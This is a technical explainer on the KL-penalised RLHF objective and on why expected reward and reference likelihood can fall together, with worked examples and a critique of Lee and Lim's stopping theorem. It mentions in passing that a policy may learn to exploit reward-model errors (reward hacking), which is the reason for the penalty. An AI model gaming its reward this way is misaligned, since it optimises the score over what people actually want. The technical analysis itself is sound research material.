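# Bi-objective degeneration in RLHF: why reward and likelihood can fall together

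## The training objective and its three terms

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using a score that stands in for human judgement. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over complete responses to a prompt. RLHF shifts that distribution toward responses that people prefer.

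*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) divides the standard pipeline into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on demonstrations of good answers. They then collect human comparisons between responses and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. The reward model gives each response y a single number, r(y). In the last stage, reinforcement learning, developers train a copy of the fine-tuned model, called the policy π, to write responses with high reward. The original model stays fixed as the reference model, π_ref.

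*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's online textbook, describes one step of the last stage as follows. The policy writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. The reference model computes the probability of that response under the original distribution. An optimiser combines the two signals and adjusts the policy's parameters slightly. Training repeats this over thousands or even millions of batches of prompts.

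The objective includes a reference model because training on reward alone goes wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that the reward model has errors and a policy trained to maximise reward may learn to exploit them. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that training on reward alone would fail even with a perfect reward model. The distribution with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the best-scoring response, so a flawless training run would produce a model that gives only one answer to each prompt. They call this distribution collapse, and cite losses of fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

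The standard remedy is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − λ · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here E_π means an average over responses that the policy itself writes, and λ, the KL coefficient, is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. (In practice J is also an average over prompts. The formulas leave the prompt out, since they hold for each prompt separately.) The divergence is

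KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y)].

The difference inside the brackets is the log ratio of a response. It can be negative for a single response, but its average over the policy's own responses is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Implementations usually compute the log ratio token by token and subtract each token's share at that token, but add the reward only at the end of the response.

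### Expanding the penalty

Splitting the log ratio into its two halves turns the objective into a sum of three terms:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] + λ · E_π[ln π_ref(y)] + λ · H(π), where H(π) = −E_π[ln π(y)]

The first term is the expected reward. The second contains the sample likelihood, which is the average log-probability that the reference model assigns to the policy's responses. Log-probabilities are negative, so a higher sample likelihood is closer to zero. The third term contains the policy's entropy, H(π), which is large when the policy spreads its probability over many responses and zero when it always produces the same one.

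The second and third terms, sample likelihood under the reference model and policy entropy, sum to −KL(π‖π_ref), which is highest when the policy matches the reference model. Maximising likelihood alone would make the policy repeat the reference model's most probable response, while maximising entropy alone would make it choose uniformly among all possible strings, nearly all of which are gibberish.

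This three-part form is older than RLHF for large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took the idea from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent pursues reward while staying near a prior policy. They applied it to recurrent networks that generate melodies and strings encoding molecules. Their objective was the reward plus the log-probability under the original network minus the log-probability under the new one. They call the last term an entropy regulariser, which makes the optimal policy non-deterministic. They also tried a simpler version without that term, but it learns a deterministic policy, so they had to reintroduce randomness by hand when generating sequences.

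Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the same penalty to language models, with a reward learned from human labels. They wrote that the penalty "plays the role of an entropy bonus" and keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In their style experiments, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, since they had asked people to judge only the style. The entropy term was therefore known from the start, and they considered it a benefit.

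Entropy is also easy to misread in training logs. H(π) is the entropy over whole responses, whereas the entropy plotted during a run is often an average over single tokens. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training with random rewards, uses such a token average and distinguishes it from the response-level sum. Neither number measures whether the likely responses are good, so a policy can have low entropy and still favor wrong answers.

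### The best possible policy

The objective has an exact solution if the policy may be any distribution at all:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ)

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives it in a few lines. Take the derivative of J with respect to the probability of one response, add a Lagrange multiplier m to keep the probabilities summing to one, and set the result to zero:

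r(y) − λ · (ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y) + 1) − m = 0

Solving for π(y) gives π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) times a factor shared by all responses. That factor must be 1/Z for the probabilities to sum to one. J is strictly concave because entropy is, so this maximum is unique.

Z is therefore a normalising constant, equal to the average of exp(r(y)/λ) over responses from the reference model. For a real language model, the sum runs over every possible text, which is too many to add up, so developers train toward π* by sampling instead of computing it directly.

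A prompt with only three possible responses shows the formula at work. Let λ = 1:

| Response | Reward r | π_ref | π_ref · exp(r/λ) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.79. A policy that starts as a copy of the reference model has an expected reward of 0.70 and no divergence, so J = 0.70. At π* the expected reward is 1.35, the sample likelihood is −1.33 and the entropy is 1.00, which gives J = 1.03 when computed from unrounded values. A collapsed policy that always answers C gets the full reward of 2, but it has no entropy and a sample likelihood of −1.61, so its J is 0.39, lower than before training. The optimal policy depends on λ, giving C more than 99.9% of the probability at λ = 0.1 but about 23% at λ = 10, close to the reference model's 20%. A response with zero probability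 under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/λ) is the evidence that the reward supplies, and π* is the posterior. A companion paper by Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022), *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, contains a short proof of the same connection, which rearranges to

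J(π) = λ · ln Z − λ · KL(π‖π*).

Since Z does not depend on the policy, raising J is the same as moving the policy closer to π* in this particular sense of distance. The Bayesian reading leaves a good deal unexplained, as its proponents concede. For instance, it offers little help in choosing λ. But it clearly separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it, and either can fail while the other is sound. If reward and sample likelihood both drop in a training run, the objective may favour that drop given the current policy, or the training algorithm may be failing to optimise the objective.

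### Two quantities that both go by "likelihood"

Papers on preference training often report that "likelihood" fell, and they do not all mean the same number. Sample likelihood is the reference model's average log-probability for whatever the policy currently writes. Response probability is the policy's own probability for one fixed response, such as the preferred answer in a dataset. The two differ both in which model does the scoring and in which text it scores. In the three-response example, training from π_ref to π* moves them in opposite directions:

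- Response probability of C, the best answer: 0.20 → 0.53, a rise.
- Sample likelihood: −1.03 → −1.33, a fall.

The reward model here gives a high score to an answer that the reference model seldom produces, so a policy that gives this answer more often produces text with lower probability under the reference model. Some loss of sample likelihood is normal when reward increases.

A joint fall occurs between two points in a training run when the expected reward E_π[r(y)] and the sample likelihood E_π[ln π_ref(y)] are both lower at the later point. The reward model and the reference model must be the same at both points, and both averages must be taken over the policy's own responses at each point. The example is not a joint fall, because its reward nearly doubles.

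Changhun Lee and Chiehyeon Lim reported simultaneous declines in reward and likelihood in 2024 and named them "bi-objective degeneration". They blamed the entropy term. That explanation seems plausible at first, because when two of the three terms in J fall, either entropy has risen enough to offset the declines or J has fallen too.

### How training follows the objective

Training cannot adjust the probability of each response separately, since a network's parameters affect all of them at once. It uses a policy gradient, an estimate of the direction in parameter space that raises the objective. Write ∇ for the derivative with respect to the parameters. Because ∇π(y) = π(y) · ∇ln π(y),

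∇E_π[r(y)] = Σ_y r(y) · ∇π(y) = E_π[r(y) · ∇ln π(y)].

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so a batch of samples is enough to estimate it. For each sampled response the optimiser takes the direction that makes the response more probable, ∇ln π(y), and multiplies it by a number, the sample weight. A positive weight pushes the probability of that response up and a negative weight pushes it down. With the KL penalty, the sample weight is

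w(y) = r(y) − λ · (ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y)) − b,

where b is a constant called the baseline.

This formula seems to skip a step. The log ratio inside the weight itself depends on the parameters, so differentiating J properly ought to produce an extra term, −λ · E_π[∇ln π(y)]. Korbak and colleagues show in the companion paper why it vanishes:

E_π[∇ln π(y)] = Σ_y ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ_y π(y) = ∇1 = 0

Probabilities always sum to one, so pushing every response up in proportion to its own probability changes nothing. For the same reason, subtracting a baseline b from every weight leaves the average update unchanged.

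Suppose the policy in the example still equals π_ref, so all log ratios are zero. With b = 0, the weights for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, so no update directly lowers the probability of the sampled response. With b = 0.7, the expected reward, the weights are −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3. If the network has one adjustable score per response, which a softmax function converts into probabilities, the average update to the three scores is −0.35, +0.09 and +0.26 for either value of b. A becomes less likely even when no weight is negative, because the updates raise the probabilities of B and C.

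A baseline does reduce the noise in the gradient estimate from each small batch, because it centres the weights near zero. Lambert describes a common choice, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, in which the policy generates several responses to each prompt and the baseline for each response is the average reward of the others. Leaving out the response's own reward keeps the estimate unbiased.

Sampling from the policy also limits which responses a negative weight can directly affect. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that training directly lowers the probability of a low-reward response only when the policy samples it. As training makes bad responses rarer, they receive fewer direct corrections. Their probability can still fall indirectly, as other responses become more likely or as the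 network generalises from similar responses.

### Samples from another model

The last few paragraphs assume on-policy training, in which the current policy generates the responses. Off-policy training uses responses from another model, μ, which may be an earlier version of the policy, the reference model or an unrelated system. Developers often train off-policy to save computation, because generating text is slow and they want several updates from each batch.

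The average is then over the wrong distribution. The correction is to multiply each sample weight by the importance ratio, π(y)/μ(y):

E_π[w(y) · ∇ln π(y)] = E_μ[(π(y)/μ(y)) · w(y) · ∇ln π(y)]

This holds as long as μ gives some probability to every response that π can write. If the policy in the example has reached π* while the samples still come from π_ref, C gets a ratio of 2.65, because the current policy writes it 2.65 times as often as π_ref, and A gets 0.36. The ratio restores the correct average, but a very large ratio on a single response can dominate a batch. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind many early RLHF systems, therefore clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1, which makes the correction somewhat less accurate.

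Without the ratio, changing the baseline also changes the average direction of training. The baseline cancels on-policy because ∇ln π(y) averages to zero over samples from π, but its average over samples from μ is generally not zero. Negative weights can therefore do damage that they would not do on-policy.

The model that supplies the samples and the model in the KL penalty have separate roles, even when they start out identical. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses an "old" policy, refreshed during training, for the first and a frozen reference for the second. The distinction has become more important as some recipes drop the penalty. Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, reports that it is disappearing from recipes for agents, systems that use tools over many steps. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and the Kimi models from K2 to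 K3 used neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert's own group found that a small penalty made collapses less severe for terminal agents but lowered the reward, and decided not to use one. These recipes focus on the gap between the policy and the model that produced the samples. A developer can still measure sample likelihood in such a run by keeping an old copy of the model, but nothing in the objective keeps that likelihood from falling.

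### Notation, and the trouble with β

| Symbol | Meaning | Elsewhere in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| π | the policy, the model in training | π_θ, p_θ |
| π_ref | the reference model | π_0, "prior"; β in Lee and Lim |
| λ | the KL coefficient | usually β; c in Jaques and colleagues; 1/β in Zhao and colleagues |
| μ | the model that wrote off-policy samples | π_old, q; β in Jaques and colleagues |
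| b | the baseline | B |

The letter β can stand for a number or a probability distribution. In most RLHF papers, including those of Raheja and Pochhi and of Fan, it is the KL coefficient. In an older reinforcement learning convention, it is the "behaviour" distribution that generated the data. Jaques and colleagues use it for the distribution that supplies their training sequences, and Lee and Lim use it for the reference model, which they call the behaviour model. "The likelihood under β" makes sense only if β is a distribution, and "a larger β" only if it is a number. A larger coefficient usually means a stronger penalty, but Zhao and colleagues multiply the divergence by 1/β, so a larger β weakens it.

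## When the exact objective lowers both reward and likelihood

Suppose that optimisation works perfectly, so that every update to the policy raises J. A joint fall then requires a gain in entropy that outweighs both losses. With Δ for the change between two points in a run with the same λ, the condition is

λ · ΔH(π) > |ΔE_π[r]| + λ · |ΔE_π[ln π_ref]|.

The policy therefore needs room to become more random. With N possible responses, entropy cannot exceed ln N, which it reaches when the policy picks uniformly among them. A uniform policy is already at this maximum, so an update that lowers both its reward and its sample likelihood must also lower J. This makes the exact objective a doubtful explanation for some of the original reports, because Lee and Lim (2024), in *Towards Pareto-Efficient RLHF*, saw joint falls mostly in randomly initialized networks, which usually start close to uniform.

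### One prompt, three starting points

Consider three responses to one prompt, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, their rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and λ = 1. Unlike in the earlier example, the response with the highest reward is also the most likely under the reference model. Multiplying each reference probability by exp(r) gives 1.359, 0.25 and 0.25, which sum to 1.859, so the optimal policy is (0.731, 0.134, 0.134).

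| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Reward | Sample likelihood | Entropy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked start | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.980 | −0.707 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| Reference model | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.500 | −1.040 | 1.040 | 0.500 |
| Uniform start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.333 | −1.155 | 1.099 | 0.277 |
| Optimum | 0.731, 0.134, 0.134 | 0.731 | −0.880 | 0.769 | 0.620 |

From the peaked start, perfect training lowers reward by 0.249 and sample likelihood by 0.173. Entropy rises by 0.657, which more than offsets the combined loss of about 0.42, so J rises from 0.385 to 0.620. From the reference model or the uniform start, reward and sample likelihood both rise on the way to the same optimum. In this example, both depend only on the probability of A, so they fall as the policy approaches the optimum if that probability starts above 0.731 and rise if it starts below.

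The sample weights show how a good answer can become less likely. With no baseline, the weight of A at the peaked start is 1 − ln(0.98/0.5) = 0.33. The weight of B is 0 − ln(0.01/0.25) = 3.22, almost ten times as large, although B has no reward. The policy produces B 25 times less often than the reference model, so the log ratio adds a large bonus to B's weight. If the network has one adjustable score per response, the average update is −0.057 for A and +0.028 each for B and C.

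### Why reward should not fall from a reference start

Most RLHF runs do not begin with such a peaked policy. In the standard pipeline, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) follows, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so J equals E_ref[r], the reference model's expected reward. Suppose that J is no lower at some later point:

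E_π[r] − λ · KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r]

Moving the penalty to the other side gives

E_π[r] ≥ E_ref[r] + λ · KL(π‖π_ref).

The divergence is never negative, so if the expected learned reward has dropped below its starting value, J must have dropped too, by the lost reward plus λ times the divergence. The cause is then an error in training, such as negative weights on borrowed samples or a mismeasured penalty, not the objective.

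This argument holds even if the policy never reaches π* and the network cannot represent it. But the inequality applies only to the learned reward, averaged over prompts. People may like the responses less even as the learned reward rises, and reward on a single prompt can fall while the average rises. No similar inequality applies to sample likelihood, which fell in the earlier example even though training started at the reference model and went exactly as intended.

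Nor does the inequality rule out a fall between two later points. A run may overshoot the optimum and come back, losing reward on the return while J rises. For any two points with the same λ, if J has not dropped, then

ΔE_π[r] ≥ λ · ΔKL(π‖π_ref).

So reward can fall without J falling only if the policy has moved closer to the reference model. In the example, the divergence shrinks from 0.595 at the peaked start to 0.111 at the optimum. A developer who sees reward fall while the divergence rises can rule out the exact objective as the cause, assuming the divergence is measured correctly. With no penalty and no entropy bonus, J is the expected reward, so any fall in reward is a fall in J.

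### The covariance condition

In the three-response example reward and likelihood rise and fall together by construction. To see how far the result extends, take a family of policies that differ only in how peaked they are, again with λ = 1:

π_s(y) ∝ exp(s · f(y)), where f(y) = r(y) + ln π_ref(y)

This is the optimal policy when s = 1. A larger s makes it more peaked, and s = 0 makes it uniform. The peaked start above has s = 2.71, and the reference model has s = 0.41.

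Let g(y) be any quantity that depends on the response. The derivative of ln π_s(y) with respect to s is f(y) − E_s[f], because normalisation subtracts the average. Multiplying by π_s(y) · g(y) and summing over responses gives

d/ds E_s[g] = E_s[g · (f − E_s[f])] = Cov_s(g, f).

The covariance is positive when g and f tend to be high for the same responses. Putting reward and then log-probability in place of g gives

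d/ds E_s[r] = Var(r) + Cov(r, ln π_ref)

d/ds E_s[ln π_ref] = Var(ln π_ref) + Cov(r, ln π_ref).

Flattening the policy means lowering s, so each average falls when its derivative is positive. Both fall exactly when

Cov(r, ln π_ref) > −min(Var r, Var ln π_ref).

The variances and the covariance are computed over the current policy's responses, so they change as the policy flattens, and the condition has to hold throughout.

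Any positive covariance satisfies the condition, and so does a mildly negative one. At the optimum of the three-response example, the covariance is 0.136, and flattening the policy further would lower both averages. The example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 behaves differently because the reference model rarely produces the best answer. At its optimum, the covariance is −0.263 and the variance of ln π_ref is only 0.119, so flattening the policy lowers its reward but raises its sample likelihood.

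For other values of λ, the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r/λ + ln π_ref). Using that exponent as f and repeating the steps gives

Cov(r, ln π_ref) > −min(Var(r)/λ, λ · Var(ln π_ref)).

Flattening lowers both average reward and average log-probability if the correlation between reward and log-probability is above −min(k, 1/k), where k is the standard deviation of λ · ln π_ref divided by the standard deviation of r. When the two standard deviations are equal, any correlation above −1 is enough. When one is ten times the other, the correlation must be above −0.1. If log-probabilities vary by about 20 between responses and rewards by about 1, the standard deviations are equal at λ = 0.05, so both averages can fall without an unusually strong penalty. Flattening can never raise both averages, because E_s[f], a weighted sum of the two, has derivative Var(f) with respect to s, which is never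 negative.

The correlation between reward and reference log-probability may well be negative for long responses. Each extra token can only lower a response's log-probability, so a reward model that favours length tends to give high scores to responses that are improbable under the reference model. Developers can check this in their own runs, because each batch already contains both values for every response.

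A real run need not stay within this family of policies. A more general rule holds for the natural gradient, a form of policy gradient that measures step size by the change in the policy's distribution instead of its parameters. If the policy's probabilities can move freely, the average of any function g of the response changes at a rate of Cov(g, w), where w is the sample weight. Reward and sample likelihood both fall when high-reward responses tend to have low weights and so do responses with high probability under the reference model. That happens if the policy already produces these responses more often than the optimal policy would.

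### Raising λ during a run

A policy can also become too peaked because the optimum moves. For the optimal policy, the same derivation with respect to 1/λ instead of s gives a derivative of Var(r) for the reward and Cov(r, ln π_ref) for the sample likelihood. Raising λ therefore lowers the optimal policy's reward whenever rewards differ between responses. It also lowers the sample likelihood if and only if the covariance is positive, which is a stricter condition than the one for flattening.

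In the three-response example, doubling λ from 1 to 2 moves the optimum to (0.622, 0.189, 0.189). Reward falls from 0.731 to 0.622, and sample likelihood falls from −0.880 to −0.955. At λ = 2, J is 0.509 for the old policy and 0.562 for the new optimum, so the move is an improvement. A training log that computes J with the current λ would show 0.620, then 0.509, then 0.562, which looks like a net loss. Values of J are comparable only if they use the same λ.

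Raising the KL coefficient λ moves the optimal policy back toward the reference model. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the fact that the optimum under one coefficient, together with the reference model, determines the optimum under any other. If λ doubles, the new optimum is the geometric mean of the old optimum and the reference model, rescaled to sum to one.

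Some training systems raise λ automatically. The controller that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues introduced in 2019 adjusts λ after each update to keep the divergence near a target. According to Lambert, it takes the relative gap between the measured divergence and the target, limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies it by 0.1 to get the fractional change in λ. λ can therefore grow by at most 2% per update, so going from 0.257 to 1 takes at least 69 updates. The documentation of PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* describes a higher coefficient as "pulling the model back towards the reference model". *PowerGenie* (2026), a system for designing power converters, multiplies its coefficient by an exponential function of the gap and keeps the result between fixed bounds.

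Such controllers seem to be becoming less common in language model training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reported that developers often adjust the coefficient, but Lambert reports that recipes with a penalty now tend to use a small fixed coefficient, and that TRL, a widely used training library, has removed its controller. Reward and likelihood are therefore more likely to fall together from this cause in older recipes.

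### Other ways to start too peaked

The peaked start in the example is the optimal policy for λ = 0.257. If a developer trains a policy to convergence with that weak penalty, then continues with λ = 1 and the same reference model, reward will fall to 0.731 and sample likelihood to −0.880. Both can also fall when a policy is first trained without a penalty and a later stage adds one.

Changing the reference model during training has a similar effect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies reference resets, in which the current policy periodically becomes the new reference. If every round converges, i rounds produce the same policy as a single round with the original reference and coefficient λ/i. In the paper's RLHF experiments, resets gave better results than using a weaker penalty from the beginning. In the three-response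 example, four rounds at λ = 1 raise the probability of A to 0.982. Returning to the original reference for a fifth round, still at λ = 1, would lower it to 0.731.

The reference can also be a broader model from the start. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the frozen reference may be a copy of the fine-tuned model or the pretrained base model. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of demonstrations can leave a model far more repetitive than its base. Suppose the base model has the example's reference probabilities and the fine-tuned model has learned to answer A 98% of the time. Training the fine-tuned model with the base model as its reference then starts from a peaked policy again, even though no reinforcement learning has taken place yet. The inequality that kept reward from falling does not apply, because the policy did not begin at the reference.

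A policy can also start out broader than the optimum. This is probably the case in *PowerGenie* when the policy starts from a pretrained checkpoint and the fine-tuned model is the reference.

### When the objective concentrates the policy instead

Researchers more often complain that RLHF makes models too repetitive. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace much of this to the objective itself. They compare two responses under the optimal policy, which removes the normalising constant:

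ln(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = ln(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/λ

If the reference model finds two responses equally probable and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy with coefficient λ = 0.001 makes the higher-reward response about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Coefficients of this size are reportedly common. The optimal policy then puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring region, and a better optimiser would not prevent this.

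*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that the optimal policy gives every response some probability if the reference model does. This is consistent with the result above, because a probability of 10⁻⁴³ satisfies the theorem, even though no one will ever sample a response that unlikely.

Concentration and a joint fall come from the same formula. What matters is whether the starting policy is broader or more peaked than the optimum, and λ moves the optimum. The three-response example gives the following results for the peaked start:

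| λ | Optimal probability of A (also the reward) | Sample likelihood at the optimum | Change from the peaked start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | −0.693 | both rise |
| 0.257 | 0.980 | −0.707 | none |
| 1 | 0.731 | −0.880 | both fall |
| 10 | 0.525 | −1.022 | both fall |

When training starts from the reference model, reward and likelihood both rise at every λ in the table. For both to fall, then, the coefficient must be large relative to the differences in reward, and a weaker penalty or a narrower model must have already made the starting policy peaked. With the tiny coefficients that GX-Chen and colleagues have in mind, the optimum is so concentrated that few starting policies could be more concentrated, at least where rewards differ.

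Changing λ can move reward and likelihood in opposite directions. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, one good region had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and another had a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The formula gives both regions equal probability at λ = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. As predicted, the region favored by the trained policies changed between λ = 0.15 and λ = 0.10. Raising λ across that threshold moves probability from the region with higher reward to the one with higher reference probability, so reward falls and sample likelihood tends to rise.

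Equal rewards are a separate case, common in mathematics and coding, where a checker gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to the rest. The reward difference between two correct answers is zero, so the optimal policy keeps them in the same proportion as the reference model, whatever λ is. If the reference strongly favours one correct answer, so will the optimal policy. A policy that favours that answer even more than the reference does will move probability back to the other correct answers, which lowers sample likelihood but leaves reward unchanged. Reward falls as well only if some probability moves to wrong answers.

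GX-Chen and colleagues tested equal rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output a random integer that is either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. Across several coefficients and random seeds, all but one run with the ordinary penalty ended up producing a single answer. Most produced only 1, which the base model already preferred. The formula explains that preference but probably not the whole collapse, since the exact optimum would keep the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. A weak penalty does little to enforce that ratio. If the base model were evenly split, dropping one answer at λ = 0.001 would lower the objective by only 0.001 · ln 2, or about 0.0007 of a reward point, and gradient noise could easily exceed that.

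### Whether such a joint fall is a failure

The move from the peaked start to the optimum is an improvement as measured by J. Korbak and colleagues would also consider it an improvement, since they interpret π* as a Bayesian posterior. On that reading, a policy that answers A 98% of the time is overconfident given its prior and the evidence from the reward, and training corrects this overconfidence.

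Some people use the penalty without wanting the distribution it defines. In an Alignment Forum discussion of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, one commenter valued the penalty mainly because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up. Someone with those aims has no reason to target π* for its own sake. For them, giving up a quarter of a reward point to regain entropy makes sense only if the extra variety helps exploration or the reward model is unreliable for the policy's most likely answer.

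In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) apply a different standard, that a model should give each answer as often as people prefer it. Under the usual statistical model of preferences, the right probabilities are proportional to exp(r), which gives A 0.576. The peaked start is above that, and so is the optimum at 0.731, because the reference model's bias toward A carries over. They call the extreme form of this bias preference collapse and show that it can occur even with a perfect reward model. Their remedy keeps the entropy term and drops the reference likelihood. In tests on Llama-2-7B, a version adapted to natural text reduced the divergence from the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57.

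The entropy term is the only one of the three that favours spread, so it is odd to treat it as a defect in itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to maximising expected reward, and argues that a KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it and needs careful tuning.

If reward and likelihood both fall while J rises, a developer who dislikes the result should change the objective by lowering λ, choosing another reference model or altering the reward. A better optimiser would reach the same unwanted policy sooner. GX-Chen and colleagues alter the reward for every response above a quality threshold to cancel differences in reference probability, which makes all good responses equally likely under the optimal policy. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs then produced both numbers about equally often while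 still earning nearly full reward. If a policy always gave the answer with the highest reward and the highest reference probability, this method would lower both the original reward and the sample likelihood, as the developer intended.

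## Lee and Lim's argument, premise by premise

Lee and Lim set λ = 1 throughout. They treat RLHF as a problem with two goals and derive the weight on each sample. They use the weight to infer when training stops and what an improvement requires, then attribute the joint fall in reward and likelihood to the entropy term. The weight is correct, but the stopping condition is wrong, and every later step depends on it.

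### Reward and likelihood as two goals

Lee and Lim take their terms from Pareto optimisation, the study of problems with several goals and no agreed way to weigh them against each other. They define one policy as dominating another if its expected reward and its likelihood are both at least as high. Moving to a dominating policy is a Pareto improvement, and a policy is Pareto-efficient if no other policy dominates it. A fall in both reward and likelihood is the reverse of a Pareto improvement.

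Read literally, the definition lets every policy dominate itself, so no policy could be efficient. Lee and Lim presumably intend the usual version, which requires a strict gain on at least one goal. A less obvious problem is that their definition uses the average probability under the reference model, E_π[π_ref(y)], while the objective uses the average log-probability. Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. A policy that always writes the middle one has an average probability of 0.39 and an average log-probability of −0.94. A policy that writes the likeliest response 70% of the time and the rarest 30% of the time has averages of 0.42 and −1.74. Moving from the first policy to the second raises likelihood by their definition but lowers it in the objective. Only the average log-probability helps explain what training on J does.

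Lee and Lim also assume that the two goals conflict, but whether they do depends on the reward model and the reference model. The goals agree in the three-response example with rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and conflict in the one with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The two-goal reading is still sound, and plotting reward and sample likelihood separately reveals changes that a plot of J alone would not show.

### When training stops

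With λ = 1 and no baseline, the sample weight is

w(y) = r(y) + ln π_ref(y) − ln π(y).

Lee and Lim call the first two terms the "bi-objective reward" and the last one the "entropy reward". Their derivation is right, including the step where the extra term vanishes.

Lee and Lim's Theorem 4.1 is that training stops only when w(y) = 0. The gradient is the average of w(y) · ∇ln π(y), so they reason that one of the two factors must be zero when training stops. They rule out ∇ln π(y) = 0, arguing that the derivative of ln π is 1/π, which is at least 1.

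But an average of products can be zero even when every product is nonzero, because positive and negative terms can cancel. Also, 1/π is the derivative of ln π with respect to π, whereas the gradient is taken with respect to the network's parameters. If the network has one adjustable score per response, the derivative of ln π(A) is 1 − π(A) with respect to A's score and −π(B) with respect to B's. At the optimum of the three-response example, these are 0.269 and −0.134. These derivatives never exceed 1, and they all approach zero as π(A) approaches 1.

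The correct condition is that the weight equals the same constant for every response. A constant weight factors out of the average, leaving E_π[∇ln π(y)], which is zero by the identity Lee and Lim use to derive the weight. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, prove that the optimal policy has equal weights, and that no other policy does if it can produce the same set of responses as the reference model. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) contains the same condition, and Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives the constant, which is λ · ln Z in this report's notation.

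In the three-response example, Z = 1.859 and ln Z = 0.620:

| Response | r | ln π_ref | −ln π* | Weight at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.693 | 0.313 | 0.620 |
| B | 0 | −1.386 | 2.006 | 0.620 |
| C | 0 | −1.386 | 2.006 | 0.620 |

No policy in this example can have a weight of zero for every response. Such a policy would need π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)), but those products sum to 1.859 instead of 1. A quicker check is to look at J, which is the average weight. Zero weights would mean J = 0, but the reference model has J = 0.5 before any training.

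Subtracting 0.620 from every reward would make Theorem 4.1 true at this optimum, without changing the optimal policy or the average gradient. Only the differences between the weights therefore matter. Tang and colleagues use this fact in a training method that minimises the variance of the weight across responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reward rises slowly if rewards barely differ among the responses that the starting policy is likely to write, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly. Their lower bound on the training time grows with the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times larger.

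Some methods deliberately set the constant to zero. Zhang lists one, GPO, which includes the constant in its exact form but drops it as an approximation in its practical loss.

### The reward upper bound in the preprint

The zero goes back at least a year before the 2024 paper. Lee and Lim (2023), in *Reward Dropout Improves Control*, a preprint on the same method, present a "reward upper bound":

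E_π[r] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref)

They interpret it to mean that a policy must move as far as possible from the reference model to maximise reward. The proof applies Jensen's inequality, which relates the logarithm of an average to the average of a logarithm, and then assumes that Z = 1. Without that assumption, the same proof gives

E_π[r] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + ln Z,

which is correct, and is just another way of writing that J cannot exceed its maximum.

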